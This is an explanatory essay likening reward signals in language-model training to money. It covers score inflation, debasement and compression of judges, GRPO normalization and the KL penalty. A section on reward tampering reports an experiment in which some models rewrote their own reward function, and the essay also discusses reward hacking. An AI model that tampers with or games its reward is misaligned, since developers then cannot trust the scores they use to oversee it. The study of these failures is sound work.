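# Inflation and debasement of reward signals in AI training

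## Reward signals and units of account

Developers use scores to train and evaluate language models. A program, a person or another model scores each answer, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score matters only because it should track quality, meaning whatever the developer wants it to stand for, such as a correct proof or advice that helps the person who asked for it. That link can weaken during training. Money has long had the same problem, since a pound or a dollar is also a number that stands for something else, and economists have terms and methods for telling when a change in the number does not reflect a change in value.

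If a model's answers average 7 out of 10 in March and 9 out of 10 in September, the answers may have improved, or the scoring may have softened, perhaps because the raters grew lenient or the developer replaced the model that does the grading. It is impossible to tell which from the two averages alone, however precisely they are computed. Similarly, if a worker's wage and all prices double, the payslip shows a large raise even though the money buys the same amount as before.

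In practice, a new version of a judge model can score the same work more leniently. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had successive versions of the same language model score a fixed set of machine learning research proposals. On 220 of these proposals, the move from Qwen 3.5 to Qwen 3.6 raised the scores by about a third of a standard deviation. If someone had been revising the proposals between the two scorings, the rise would have looked like progress.

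### Money as a measure

A unit of account is the unit in which people state and compare values. In a Bank of England speech, *It's all about the role of money*, Benjamin (2026) lists this as one of three functions of money, along with storing value and serving as a means of exchange. If a coffee costs £3 and a loan is £100,000, anyone can compare the two without working out how many coffees the loan would buy. This works only if every pound is worth the same, whatever form it takes. Central bankers call this requirement singleness, and it means that a pound in a bank account must exchange at par for a pound coin.

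The nominal value of a wage is the number of pounds in it, and its real value is what those pounds buy. Inflation is a rise in the general level of prices, so each unit of money buys less. In extreme cases, the nominal value can mean very little. The German mark kept its name from 1918 to 1923, but according to figures in the Bank of England's *Money in the modern economy*, prices in marks rose more than 300-billion-fold over those years.

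Statisticians use a price index to separate real changes from nominal ones. They fix a basket of goods, find what it costs in each period, and divide wages by that cost. If a monthly wage rises from £2,000 to £4,000 while the cost of the basket rises from £1,000 to £2,000, the worker can still buy two baskets, so the real wage has not changed. The method depends on the basket staying the same, which it never quite does. When this year's telephone is better than last year's and costs more, part of the increase reflects the improvement, and the statistician has to estimate how much.

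Precious-metal coins add a further distinction, between a coin's legal value and its metal content. The English silver penny always counted as one penny, and 240 always made a pound, however much silver they held. Munro (2010), in *The Coinages and Monetary Policies of Henry VIII (r. 1509-1547)*, defines debasement as a reduction in the precious metal that the unit of account represents. A mint could do this by adding more copper to the alloy or by striking lighter coins. A ruler could also raise a coin's stated value without changing the coin. When the gold noble rose from 80 pence to 88, each penny of account stood for about 9% less gold.

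English silver coins were normally 92.5% pure. Henry VIII began the Great Debasement in the 1540s, and purity fell as low as 25%. At that purity, a given amount of silver made 3.7 times as many pennies of the same weight. *Restoring England's currency*, from Royal Museums Greenwich, recounts that the new coins circulated at the same face value as the old ones. The Crown took a fee on minting, so it profited from every extra coin. Munro argues that the Crown used these profits to fight France and Scotland.

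Debasement reduces the precious metal in a coin, but it need not cause a proportional amount of inflation, which is a fall in what money buys. Munro finds that English prices rose less during the Great Debasement than standard monetary formulae would predict.

### How scores train a language model

In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives a number called a reward, and shifts towards the actions that earned more of it. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) introduces the idea with a thermostat that receives a reward of 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. After much trial and error, it learns to heat the room when the room is cold. A system's policy is the rule it uses to choose what to do. For a language model, the policy is the model itself. Given a prompt, the model assigns a probability to every possible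 answer, and training adjusts those probabilities.

The thermostat's reward is easy to write down, and some rewards for language models are too. A program can compare the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, or run tests on a piece of code. No such program exists for a letter of condolence, so for requests like that developers have mostly learned the reward from people.

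They begin by collecting comparisons. A person sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one, which is easier than putting a number on either. The developer then trains a reward model on many such choices. This is usually a language model with a small extra layer that takes in a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number, $r$. The link between that number and the recorded choices is a formula known as the Bradley-Terry model:

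$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

If two answers have equal scores, the formula gives each an even chance of being preferred. An answer that leads by one point has a 73% chance, and one that leads by two points has an 88% chance. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. For each comparison, it minimizes $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$, which shrinks as the preferred answer's lead grows.

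Only the difference between the scores enters the formula. Scores of 5 and 7 give the same prediction as scores of 105 and 107, so the zero point of the scale is arbitrary. Because people compare answers to the same prompt, adding a different constant to the scores for each prompt would fit the data just as well. This is why Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, describe such scores as meaningful only within one prompt. A 7 for a poem and a 7 for a tax question need not indicate equal quality. In monetary terms, the reward point lacks singleness. The constants are unlikely to differ wildly, since a single network scores all the prompts, but the comparisons do not determine them. The comparisons also do not give a reward model and its retrained successor a common zero point.

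With the reward model in place, reinforcement learning proper can start. The policy writes answers to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an update makes the better-scoring answers more probable. Left to run freely, this process tends to find answers that the reward model overrates. Developers therefore usually add a KL penalty, which charges the policy for moving away from the model it started as. The policy $\pi$ then maximizes

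$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

where $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is the policy's answer and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting model. The KL divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how differently the two models spread their probabilities over answers. It is zero when they agree completely. The developer chooses $\beta$, and a larger value keeps the policy closer to home. One can read $\beta$ as an exchange rate, since it fixes how many reward points a unit of divergence costs.

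Many developers now use a judge in place of a reward model of this kind, or alongside one. A judge is a language model that receives written instructions and one or two answers, and returns a score or a verdict. Agnihotri and Kapoor describe the use of judges in recent Chinese models. DeepSeek-V4's developers dropped reward models that output only a number, and the policy itself now grades answers against a rubric, a written list of criteria. For Kimi K3, a judge writes the rubric and then ranks the candidate answers in a knockout tournament of pairwise comparisons. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) lists GLM-5 and Qwen3 among the systems that use such criteria in training or data preparation, and cautions that companies often document the practice only in part.

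A judge's score of "8 out of 10" may have no fixed meaning, even though its format and the reasons attached can make it look more solid than a reward model's score. Agnihotri and Kapoor propose testing whether such scores are calibrated, meaning that about 80% of all answers scored 0.8 should be correct. Of the signals used in training, a score that passes this test is the closest to a coin of guaranteed fineness. According to them, neither the DeepSeek-V4 report nor the two Kimi reports state whether the judges' scores pass it.

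The last piece is a way of turning scores into updates. Many current systems use group-relative scoring, which comes from an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The policy writes several answers to the same prompt, and each answer counts for as much as it stands above or below the others:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the score of answer $i$, $G$ is the number of answers in the group, and std is the standard deviation of the group's scores. Training makes answer $i$ more likely if $A_i$ is positive and less likely if it is negative.

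Take eight attempts at a mathematics problem, with a score of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If four attempts succeed, each correct answer gets +1 and each wrong one gets −1. If only one succeeds, that answer gets about +2.65 and the seven failures get about −0.38 each. The same raw score of 1 is thus worth more than twice as much on the harder problem. If all eight fail, every $A_i$ is zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt. (The formula would then divide zero by zero, so implementations add a tiny constant underneath.)

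Dividing by the standard deviation is contentious because it gives extra weight to prompts on which nearly all attempts succeed or nearly all fail. Lambert describes a variant, Dr. GRPO, that omits the division and uses only the score minus the mean. The lone success then gets 0.875, and each correct answer in the evenly split group gets 0.5. Lambert notes that omitting the division also has a drawback, since a rare success on a hard problem may be what the policy most needs to learn from.

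Suppose the score jumped from 7 to 9 because the judge became lenient and added two points to every answer in a group. Under group-relative scoring, the group's mean also rises by two, so the policy receives the same update it would have received before. The developer's chart of average scores still shows a large improvement.

### What corresponds to what

The table lists monetary terms beside training terms. An anchor set is a fixed set of examples of known quality that a developer rescores from time to time to see whether the judge has changed. If the set averaged 7 in March and averages 9 in September, the judge has become more lenient.

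| Money | Training | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of account, such as the pound | Reward point | Loose, since a point may differ from prompt to prompt |
| Nominal value; a coin's face value | Score | Close |
| Real value | Quality of the answer | Close, though quality is harder to observe than a basket of goods |
| Metal content of a coin | How far the score depends on quality | Close |
| Mint | Reward model, judge or human rater | Partial, since a mint profits from debasement |
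| Price index | Anchor set | Close |
| Money supply | None | No clear match |
| Spending | None | No clear match |
| Prices | None | No clear match |

The blanks at the bottom of the table matter because much of the economics of inflation is about what those rows describe. As Benjamin explains, banks create most of the money in use when they lend, and the speed at which money circulates affects how much activity it supports. Reward points do not circulate. A judge can give every answer full marks without drawing on any stock of points, and the policy cannot save the points or buy anything with them. The score has no further use after the update. An economist might explain a general rise in prices by too much money being spent on too few goods, but a general rise in scores cannot be explained that way. It must come from the answers or from how the scores are produced.

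Prices are a slightly less clear case. The coefficient $\beta$ in the KL penalty resembles a price because it sets how many reward points are deducted per unit of KL divergence. But the developer sets $\beta$ by hand, and there are no buyers or sellers to change it.

No single work seems to set out the whole comparison between reward signals and units of account. Its parts come from monetary economics, studies of ratings and grades, and machine learning. Writing about monetary policy in the 1970s, the British economist Charles Goodhart argued that a statistical regularity tends to break down once the authorities try to use it for control. In *Reputation Inflation*, Filippas, Horton and Golden (2019) used the title phrase for online ratings that rise although the raters are no more satisfied, and compared measuring this to accounting for quality change in price indices. In *Reward Inflation*,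 Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) borrow from monetary economics most literally. They deliberately scale rewards up during training, distinguish nominal from real reward, and call the controller that adjusts the inflation rate "Fed".

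## Inflation, debasement and two other kinds of drift

Proxy drift is any change over time in the relation between score and quality. Its main forms are redenomination, score inflation, compression and debasement. The repair depends on what changed. If a judge has begun to add two points to every answer, the developer can subtract them, but no arithmetic on the scores will help if the judge has begun to reward elegant wording instead of correct content.

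### A formula for the judge

Zhang and Yang, who compared successive versions of judge models, describe a judge with a short formula:

$$s(x) = g\big(w \cdot z(x) + b\big)$$

Here $x$ is an answer, and $z(x)$ is a list of the judge's assessments of it, one for each criterion, such as soundness or novelty. The weights $w$ set how much each criterion counts. The offset $b$ shifts the weighted sum by the same amount for every answer. The function $g$ turns the shifted sum into the score the judge reports, and a larger sum always gives a higher score.

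Zhang and Yang use the formula to compare one judge with another. Determining whether a score has drifted away from quality also requires knowing which weights the judge should have. Suppose there are two criteria, quality and polish (how smoothly the answer reads), and the developer cares only about quality. The right weights are then 1 for quality and 0 for polish. Take five answers with quality 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and polish 5, 1, 4, 2 and 3. If the judge has the right weights, an offset of zero and a $g$ that leaves the weighted sum unchanged, the scores are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which average 3.

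### The four kinds of drift

Redenomination multiplies every score by the same positive factor. With a factor of ten, the five answers get 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50. Their order stays the same, and the best answer still scores five times as much as the worst. In the formula, only the scale of $g$ changes.

Countries rescale a currency when they drop zeros from it, as Syria did with two zeros in January 2026. Maucourant Atallah (2026), in *Syria replaces a third of its cash in weeks*, notes that this does not change what the currency is worth. A dollar had cost about 10,000 old pounds, or 100 new ones. The pound had already lost more than 99% of its value since 2011, and removing the zeros restored none of it. Rewards behave similarly in standard reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019) proves that multiplying all rewards by a positive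 constant, or adding a constant to them, leaves the optimal policy unchanged, though it can still affect how training reaches that policy.

Score inflation means that work of unchanged quality gets higher scores than before. If the judge adds two points to everything, the scores become 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, and the average rises to 5. In the formula, $b$ goes from 0 to 2.

Read literally, this definition would also cover the redenomination above, since the weakest answer went from 1 to 10. One therefore has to convert both sets of scores to the same unit before checking whether they rose. Redenomination and inflation have different effects on other numbers stated in that unit. When a country redenominates, debts and wages convert along with prices. Under inflation, a debt of £1,000 stays at £1,000 and becomes easier to repay. A developer's pass mark is like the debt. If answers need a 4 to pass,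 two of the five pass at first. After a redenomination, the developer raises the pass mark to 40, and the same two pass. After inflation, the pass mark is still 4, and four answers pass, including the one of quality 2.

Compression means that scores move closer together, which hides differences in quality. Suppose the judge adds two points but cannot go above 5. The scores are now 3, 4, 5, 5 and 5. The two weakest answers have only had their scores inflated, but the three best can no longer be told apart, because $g$ is flat at the top. (Zhang and Yang require $g$ to keep rising, however slightly, so a hard ceiling is the extreme version of their case.) Compression can also occur without a ceiling or inflation. For example, a judge that gives every answer a 3 compresses the scores completely but leaves the average unchanged.

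Debasement means that the score comes to depend less on quality and more on something else, so that some better work ranks below worse. Suppose the judge starts to average quality and polish with equal weights. The five answers now get 3, 1.5, 3.5, 3 and 4. The answer of quality 1 now scores higher than the answer of quality 2, and the answer of quality 3 scores higher than the answer of quality 4. Of the ten possible pairs, these two are reversed and one, the answers of quality 1 and 4, is tied. In the formula, the direction of $w$ has changed.

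*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) uses the same form for a faulty reward, $r = \alpha q + (1-\alpha)s$, where $q$ is how acceptable an answer really is and $s$ is a spurious score. The share $\alpha$ corresponds to a coin's fineness, and debasement lowers $\alpha$.

| Drift | Scores | Average | Pairs reversed | Pairs tied | What moves | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
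| None | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 0 | 0 | Nothing | None needed |
| Redenomination | 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 | 30 | 0 | 0 | Scale of $g$ | Divide by 10 |
| Score inflation | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | 5 | 0 | 0 | $b$ | Subtract 2 |
| Compression | 3, 4, 5, 5, 5 | 4.4 | 0 | 3 | Slope of $g$ | Stop using the score until the judge can tell answers apart |
| Debasement | 3, 1.5, 3.5, 3, 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | Direction of $w$ | Score the answers again with a sounder judge |

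### Which changes arithmetic can undo

Zhang and Yang sort changes of judge into three classes. A change of origin moves $b$, a change of order turns $w$, and a loss of resolution flattens $g$. Redenomination is not one of their classes, but their proof about converting scores covers it. If the new weights are a positive multiple $c$ of the old ones, then anyone who knows the two judges' parameters can compute each new score from the old score alone:

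$$h(s) = g_{\text{new}}\big(c\,(g_{\text{old}}^{-1}(s) - b_{\text{old}}) + b_{\text{new}}\big)$$

The conversion $h$ first undoes the old $g$, then subtracts the old offset, rescales, adds the new offset and applies the new $g$. For the redenomination above, this reduces to $h(s) = 10s$, and for the inflation, to $h(s) = s + 2$. Both can be inverted to recover the old scores. In practice nobody knows the parameters, so the developer has to estimate the conversion from answers that both judges have scored.

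The compressed scores can't be converted back to the old ones. An old 4 always becomes a 5, but a new 5 may have been a 3, a 4 or a 5. Zhang and Yang recommend withholding such a judge or changing the conditions under which it works, and warn that recalibrating it achieves nothing.

If $w$ has changed direction and the answers are varied enough, no increasing conversion exists. The proof looks for a pair of answers on which the two judges disagree. Going from the worst answer to the next one adds 1 point of quality and takes away 4 points of polish. Under the old weights the sum rises by 1. Under the new ones it falls by 1.5, and an increasing function cannot turn a rise into a fall. A more complicated function does not help either. Imagine a sixth answer with quality 3 and polish 2. The old judge gives it a 3, the same as the existing answer of quality 3, but the new judge gives it 2.5 and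 the other one 3.5. The old score does not contain the information needed to tell them apart. (Oddly, a judge that ranked everything exactly backwards would be easier to repair, since the developer could just flip the scale.)

Zhang and Yang recommend rescoring the old work after a change of order. Using one judge for everything makes the scores comparable. But if that judge is debased, all the scores will be too, so the developer also needs some reason to trust the judge's weights.

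So far the comparison has been between single answers. Training compares policies, which is harder because a policy's score is an average over many answers. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues call a proxy reward and a true reward hackable if some change of policy raises one and lowers the other. They call two rewards equivalent if both rank all the policies under consideration in the same order. One reward is a simplification of another if it turns some differences between policies into ties and reverses none. These three relations resemble debasement, harmless rescaling and compression, respectively, and they match well for single answers.

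Compressed scores can rank a worse policy above a better one on average, even though they never rank a worse answer above a better one. Suppose one policy always writes the answer of quality 3, and another writes the answer of quality 5 half the time and the answer of quality 2 the other half. The second policy is better, with an average quality of 3.5, but on the compressed scale it averages only 4.5 while the first gets 5. Skalse and colleagues prove that such reversals are close to unavoidable. If every policy that randomizes between actions is allowed, two rewards are hackable unless they are equivalent or one of them is constant.

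The same problem limits the repairs. A nonlinear conversion of the scores can keep every answer in the same order and still change which policy has the higher average. Only multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant are guaranteed not to change this.

### Debasement with a steady average

The debased scores average exactly 3, as the sound ones did, so a chart of average scores would show a flat line. The worst answer gained two points for its polish and the middle one gained half a point, but the other three lost two and a half points between them.

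The scores did bunch up slightly, so a careful developer might notice a change in the histogram, but only by luck. A judge that scored polish alone would give 5, 1, 4, 2 and 3. These are the original five scores in a different order, so the average and histogram are unchanged, but six of the ten pairs are now in the wrong order. With a pass mark of 4, this judge would accept the answers of quality 1 and 3 and reject the best one. A stable average is therefore no evidence that the signal is sound. To find out, a developer has to check the scores of answers whose quality is known from another source.

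Coinage differs here, because prices normally rise once the extra pennies from a debasement enter circulation. Munro (2012), in *The Technology and Economics of Coinage Debasements*, shows that if a coin loses a fraction $x$ of its metal, the coined value of a given weight of silver rises by $1/(1-x) - 1$, so a 10% debasement raises it by 11.1%. The Flemish penny lost about 60% of its silver between 1384 and 1482, which raised the coined value of silver by 152%. As in Henry VIII's England, consumer prices rose less than this, by 61% over roughly the same period. After the debasement of 1416, they fell by 22% in two years.

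So medieval prices were an unreliable sign of debasement, but they usually rose when it happened. Average scores can move either way. When a judge shifts weight from quality to polish, the average score rises if the answers average higher on polish than on quality, and falls if they average lower. In the example, both criteria average 3, so the average score stays the same.

Munro also explains why people kept accepting debased pennies at face value. Mints struck coins by hammer, so no two weighed quite the same, and people would have had to weigh many of them to detect a modest debasement. Touchstones, which tested fineness, were accurate to within 5 to 10% at best. Similarly, when a judge's scores for the same answer vary, a small shift in its weights is hard to see in any single score and shows up only over many answers.

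### Other failures that look similar

If the answers really get better, $z$ changes but the judge doesn't. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) separates this from a change in the judge by tracking the gap between the judge's scores and human labels on an anchor set. Because the examples and labels never change, only a change in the judge can move the gap.

This test can locate a change in the judge, but debasement depends on both the judge and the answers, so it can happen without the judge changing. Suppose the judge had given half its weight to polish from the beginning, but the policy's early answers all had polish 3. Their scores would have been 2, 2.5, 3, 3.5 and 4, in order of quality. Later the policy starts to write answers whose polish varies, like the original five, and the scores become 3, 1.5, 3.5, 3 and 4. The values of $w$, $b$ and $g$ are unchanged and the anchor set shows no change,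 but the score has become a worse guide to quality.

What people want may also change. If users come to prefer short answers, the old weights are out of date, even though neither the judge nor the policy has changed. The remedy is to update the judge. The updated judge will then reverse the order of some pairs, which looks like debasement to anyone still using the old standard. It would also score worse against human labels collected before the change, just as a price index becomes inaccurate when people stop buying the goods in its basket.

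In reward tampering, the model interferes with the process that produces the score. Skalse and colleagues mention tampering with sensors and the memory that stores the reward. The formula no longer applies, because the score does not come from assessing the answer. The monetary counterpart would be altering a bank's ledger, which requires no change to the coinage. Evidence of reward tampering in language models is limited. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews a 2024 experiment in which developers trained models on a series of tasks that were progressively easier to game. Some models went on to rewrite their own reward function, which the training had never taught them to do. This happened in less than 1% of cases, under training conditions that may not arise naturally, but later training against gaming did not eliminate it.

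There is no sharp border between tampering and ordinary exploitation of a bad score. Skalse and colleagues point out that a reward could in principle forbid tampering, as long as it can detect the effects, and a model that tampered anyway would be earning a bad reward. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) similarly distinguishes flawed rewards from reasonable rewards in a badly built environment, where the model finds a bug that lets it skip the task. The distinction is useful mainly because the two problems need different repairs. A flawed reward needs rewriting, while a bug has to be fixed in the environment, and new weights for the judge would not help.

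*Proof-of-Use* (2025) describes goal misgeneralization as the pursuit of unintended objectives despite correct training feedback. Suppose the correct answer to every training question also happens to be the longest. A model could learn to write long answers and still deserve every point it received. On new questions, it would write long, wrong answers. The fault would be in what the model learned. There would be no proxy drift, because a sound judge would give those answers low scores and the score would still track quality.

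### Hard cases

Health researchers found several of these problems in questionnaires long before anyone used judges to score language models. In *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes*, Vanier, Oort and colleagues (2021) note that patients with life-threatening diseases sometimes report a stable or improving quality of life. They say a response shift occurs whenever change in what the questionnaire is meant to measure does not fully explain the change in a person's answers. Apart from the setting, this is nearly the same as the definition of proxy drift.

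In one of their examples, a patient rates chronic back pain at 5 out of 10, where 10 is the worst pain imaginable. The patient then has renal colic, which is far worse than anything they had imagined, and afterwards rates the same back pain at 3. By the definitions above this is deflation, since an unchanged condition has received a lower number. It is deflation even though the patient now understands the scale better, because the definitions describe only the change in the numbers, not how well the rater judges. Similarly, a rater who has just seen some brilliant answers may mark down an ordinary one.

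Better information can also change the order. If a rater who was fooled by polish learns to see through it, the scores might go from 3, 1.5, 3.5, 3 and 4 to 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. This change undoes the debasement in the example, with the same two reversals in order and the same average of 3. The scores alone don't show which list is sound. Zhang and Yang found a real case among their six judges, where the model that agreed best with human reviewers about soundness had also reordered the proposals relative to its predecessor. Telling whether such a change is debasement or a correction requires a separate measure of quality.

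In a more awkward case, the informed rater keeps the same weights but notices an error they used to miss. In the formula, this changes $z$, which Zhang and Yang assume is the same for both judges. They acknowledge that this assumption is an idealization and that their judges sometimes read the same proposal differently.

Vanier and colleagues describe an early attempt to deal with changing standards. In 1979 Howard and colleagues studied a course meant to reduce dogmatism. Participants rated themselves as more dogmatic afterward, although interviews suggested that the course had helped. The researchers attributed this to participants having acquired a stricter idea of dogmatism. They proposed asking participants, at the end, to rate how dogmatic they had been at the start, so that the before and after ratings would use the same standard. But people misremember, and may assume they improved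 because they expected to. Language models avoid this problem because their old answers are on file and the current judge can score them again.

Statisticians can sometimes tell a change of weights from a change of offset if they have several measurements of each person. *Response shift after coronary revascularization* compared patients' questionnaires before and after heart treatment. One subscale had become more closely tied to overall physical health, which the paper interpreted as a change in the subscale's importance, much like a change in $w$. Another had shifted downwards, which it interpreted as recalibration, like a change in $b$. Both effects were small. A judge that reports only a total provides much less information for this kind of analysis than one that scores each criterion separately.

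The average score can also fall because the questions get harder. Suppose it falls from 3 to 2 for this reason, while the policy and the judge stay the same. The answers are worse and the judge is right to score them lower, so the relation between score and quality has not drifted. But anyone who reads the average as a measure of the model's ability will wrongly conclude that the model has deteriorated. Educational testing distinguishes rater drift from item drift. As *Accuracy of performance-test linking based on a many-facet Rasch model* explains, the first is a change in the people who mark, and the second is a change in how the questions function.

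Anchors only partly help here. Harder questions do not affect the fixed examples, so Li's method would correctly indicate that the judge had not changed. But it distinguishes only between the judge and everything else, so it would indicate that the system had changed. To tell whether the model is weaker or the questions are harder, the developer has to give the old model the new questions, or the new model the old ones.

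The last case is a rubric that gains a criterion. If the new criterion carries extra points, the totals may rise for that reason alone, and the developer has to put both versions on a common scale before comparing them. Whether the change makes the score a better measure of quality depends on why the criterion was added. Skalse and colleagues use the example of a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important to the owner. If the reward counts only the attic, the robot will prefer cleaning the attic to cleaning both other rooms. Once the reward also counts the bedroom, the robot never prefers cleaning one room to cleaning two. Counting the bedroom brings the score closer to quality because the owner always wanted that room cleaned, but it would be debasement if the owner had never cared about it.

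The owner's idea of a clean house may also have changed. Vanier and colleagues call this reconceptualization, and give the example of someone who, after a depression, counts exhaustion as part of mental health rather than physical health. The old and new scores then measure different things, so the developer can't meaningfully say whether the score went up until they pick one definition and apply it to both sets of answers.

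## When the scale of the reward changes during training

Economists call money neutral if a change in its quantity moves prices and wages but leaves output, employment and other real quantities unchanged. If every price, wage, debt and bank balance doubled overnight, nobody would be richer or poorer. In practice these amounts do not all move together, because some, such as existing debts, are fixed in pounds. Many economists regard money as roughly neutral in the long run but not in the short run.

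If every reward doubles, the best policy stays the same as long as there is no KL penalty. But a training run usually contains other numbers stated in reward points, and these may not double. The run also stops before it reaches the best policy, so the scale of the reward can affect how far it gets.

### Doubling the reward under a KL penalty

The coefficient $\beta$ in the KL penalty is one of those other numbers. For a given reward and a given $\beta$, the penalized objective has an exact solution, which Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *InfAlign*, use as their starting point:

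$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

An answer's new probability is its old probability multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$, then divided by the total so that the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the starting model writes two answers equally often, their rewards are 1 and 0, and $\beta$ is 1. The multipliers are then 2.72 and 1, and the better answer gets 2.72/3.72, or 73%. If both rewards double, to 2 and 0, the multipliers are 7.39 and 1, and the better answer gets 88%. Adding 5 to both original rewards makes each multiplier about 148 times larger, but this cancels in the division, so the better answer still gets 73%.

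| Rewards | $\beta$ | Probability of the better answer | KL divergence from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 73% | 0.11 |
| 2 and 0 | 1 | 88% | 0.33 |
| 2 and 0 | 2 | 73% | 0.11 |
| 6 and 5 | 1 | 73% | 0.11 |

Doubling the rewards is harmless if $\beta$ doubles too. If $\beta$ stays at 1, the penalty for moving away from the starting model halves relative to the rewards, just as a debt fixed in pounds loses half its real value when prices double. The policy then moves about three times as far from the starting model, with no new information about which answer is better. If the reward model has ranked the two answers wrongly, the doubled scale makes the policy favour the wrong one more strongly.

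The scale also matters without a KL penalty, because in the simplest training methods the size of each update is proportional to the rewards. Doubling the rewards has the same effect as doubling the learning rate, which sets the step size of each update. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that very large rewards make updates too aggressive and very small ones make them vanish. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves a version of the second claim: if the scores of the policy's answers barely differ, the policy stays close to its starting point for a long time, even if the reward model ranks every answer correctly.

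Adding a constant to the reward is harmless when each answer receives a single score, but not always when there is a reward at every step. Suppose an agent in a maze gets 10 points for leaving. If it also gets 1 point for every step, it scores higher by wandering for twenty steps before leaving than by leaving at once.

### Why group-relative scoring ignores the units

Group-relative scoring removes the scale before it can affect the update. If every reward in a group is multiplied by a positive number $a$ and then increased by $b$, the group's mean $\mu$ becomes $a\mu + b$ and its standard deviation $\sigma$ becomes $a\sigma$. The new advantage is

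$$\frac{(a r_i + b) - (a\mu + b)}{a\sigma} = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

which is the old one. *MO-GRPO* (2025) gives this short proof, and *ViRA* (2026) shows that $a$ and $b$ may even differ from prompt to prompt. A batch could therefore mix poems scored out of 10 with mathematics problems scored out of 100. *SetGRPO* (2026) tested the result on stored groups of answers with four combinations of rescaling and shifting, and found no systematic change in the training coefficients. In the original form of GRPO, the KL penalty is a separate term that joins the objective after this step, so the reward's scale never meets $\beta$ at all.

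This depends on the division by the standard deviation. Dr. GRPO only subtracts the mean, so doubling the rewards doubles its advantages. According to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), the important difference between these methods is how they treat the standard deviation. *ViRA* analyses a compromise that divides by a single scale for the whole batch, which cancels a factor that all the prompts share but not one that varies between them.

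The division cancels a change of scale only if all answers in a group share the same factor, and they may not when the reward is a sum. Suppose one answer gets 3 points for correctness and none for style, while another gets 1 for each. The first leads by 3 to 2. If the developer multiplies style points by four, the second leads by 5 to 3, and training favours it. *MO-GRPO* proves that such reversals are possible whenever two criteria pull in opposite directions. Rescaling one criterion changes the direction of the weights $w$, so it is not a redenomination, and if nobody wanted style to count for more, it is debasement. *MO-GRPO* instead normalizes each criterion separately before adding them. This cancels the units of each criterion, but it in effect gives each one a weight that depends on how much its scores vary.

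Group-relative scoring also cannot cancel a factor that depends on what each answer did, because that factor can differ between answers. *CodeGrep* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to search a code repository and list the files that a second model would need to fix a bug. To discourage excessive searching, its first version reduced the reward of any attempt that averaged more than four tool calls per turn. An attempt with eight calls per turn kept half its reward, so one that had earned 0.8 dropped to 0.4 and fell behind an attempt that earned 0.6 with four calls per turn.

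After about 900 training steps, the first version had drifted 3.4 times as far from its starting model as the second, which applied a discount only after the group comparison (a KL divergence of 0.31 against 0.09). Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to where the discount was applied, but they also changed its formula. The new discount shrank the updates from attempts with fewer than four calls per turn and left those with more unchanged, so the two versions pushed the policy in different directions. The extra drift did not clearly harm accuracy, since the second model fixed 27.0% of the test bugs with files from the first version and 26.6% with files from the second. The first version's files saved less effort, however. On bugs it solved, the second model used 0.6% fewer tokens with them than without any help, and 7% fewer with the second version's files.

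### Scores without a common zero

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, doubling all of a reward model's scores would change the predicted preference probabilities, but adding the same number to all of them would not. The scores therefore have a fixed unit but no fixed zero. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) accordingly calls a reward model a proxy and "not an absolute measurement device".

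Even the unit of reward isn't entirely fixed, because longer training can stretch the scale. If everyone prefers the same answer in a pair, the training loss keeps falling as the gap between the two answers' rewards grows.

Suppose a reward model scores two answers 2.1 and 1.1, and its retrained successor scores them −3.4 and −4.4. Both models predict the same preference, but a chart of rewards spanning the replacement would show a fall of 5.5 points even though the answers had not changed. Differences between prompts are harder to notice because they do not coincide with a change of model.

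Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) measured those differences in *Poolwise* by scoring answers from HelpSteer2, a dataset with human ratings of helpfulness. For six open reward models, between 34% and 64% of the variation in scores came from differences in the average score between prompts. For the human ratings of the same answers, the figure was about zero, meaning that the raters found the answers to one prompt about as good, on average, as the answers to another.

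Subtracting each prompt's average score can make the selected answers worse. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested this on HelpSteer, an older dataset in which human ratings differ between prompts. Each of six reward models picked the top-scoring 30% of answers from a pool covering 378 prompts. The researchers then subtracted from every score the average score of separately generated answers to the same prompt, and the models picked again. The order within each prompt stayed the same, but the average helpfulness of the selected answers fell for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. The three models trained only on pairwise comparisons lost 0.15 to 0.33 points. The differences in their average scores between prompts evidently contained some information about quality, even though the pairwise loss didn't require it.

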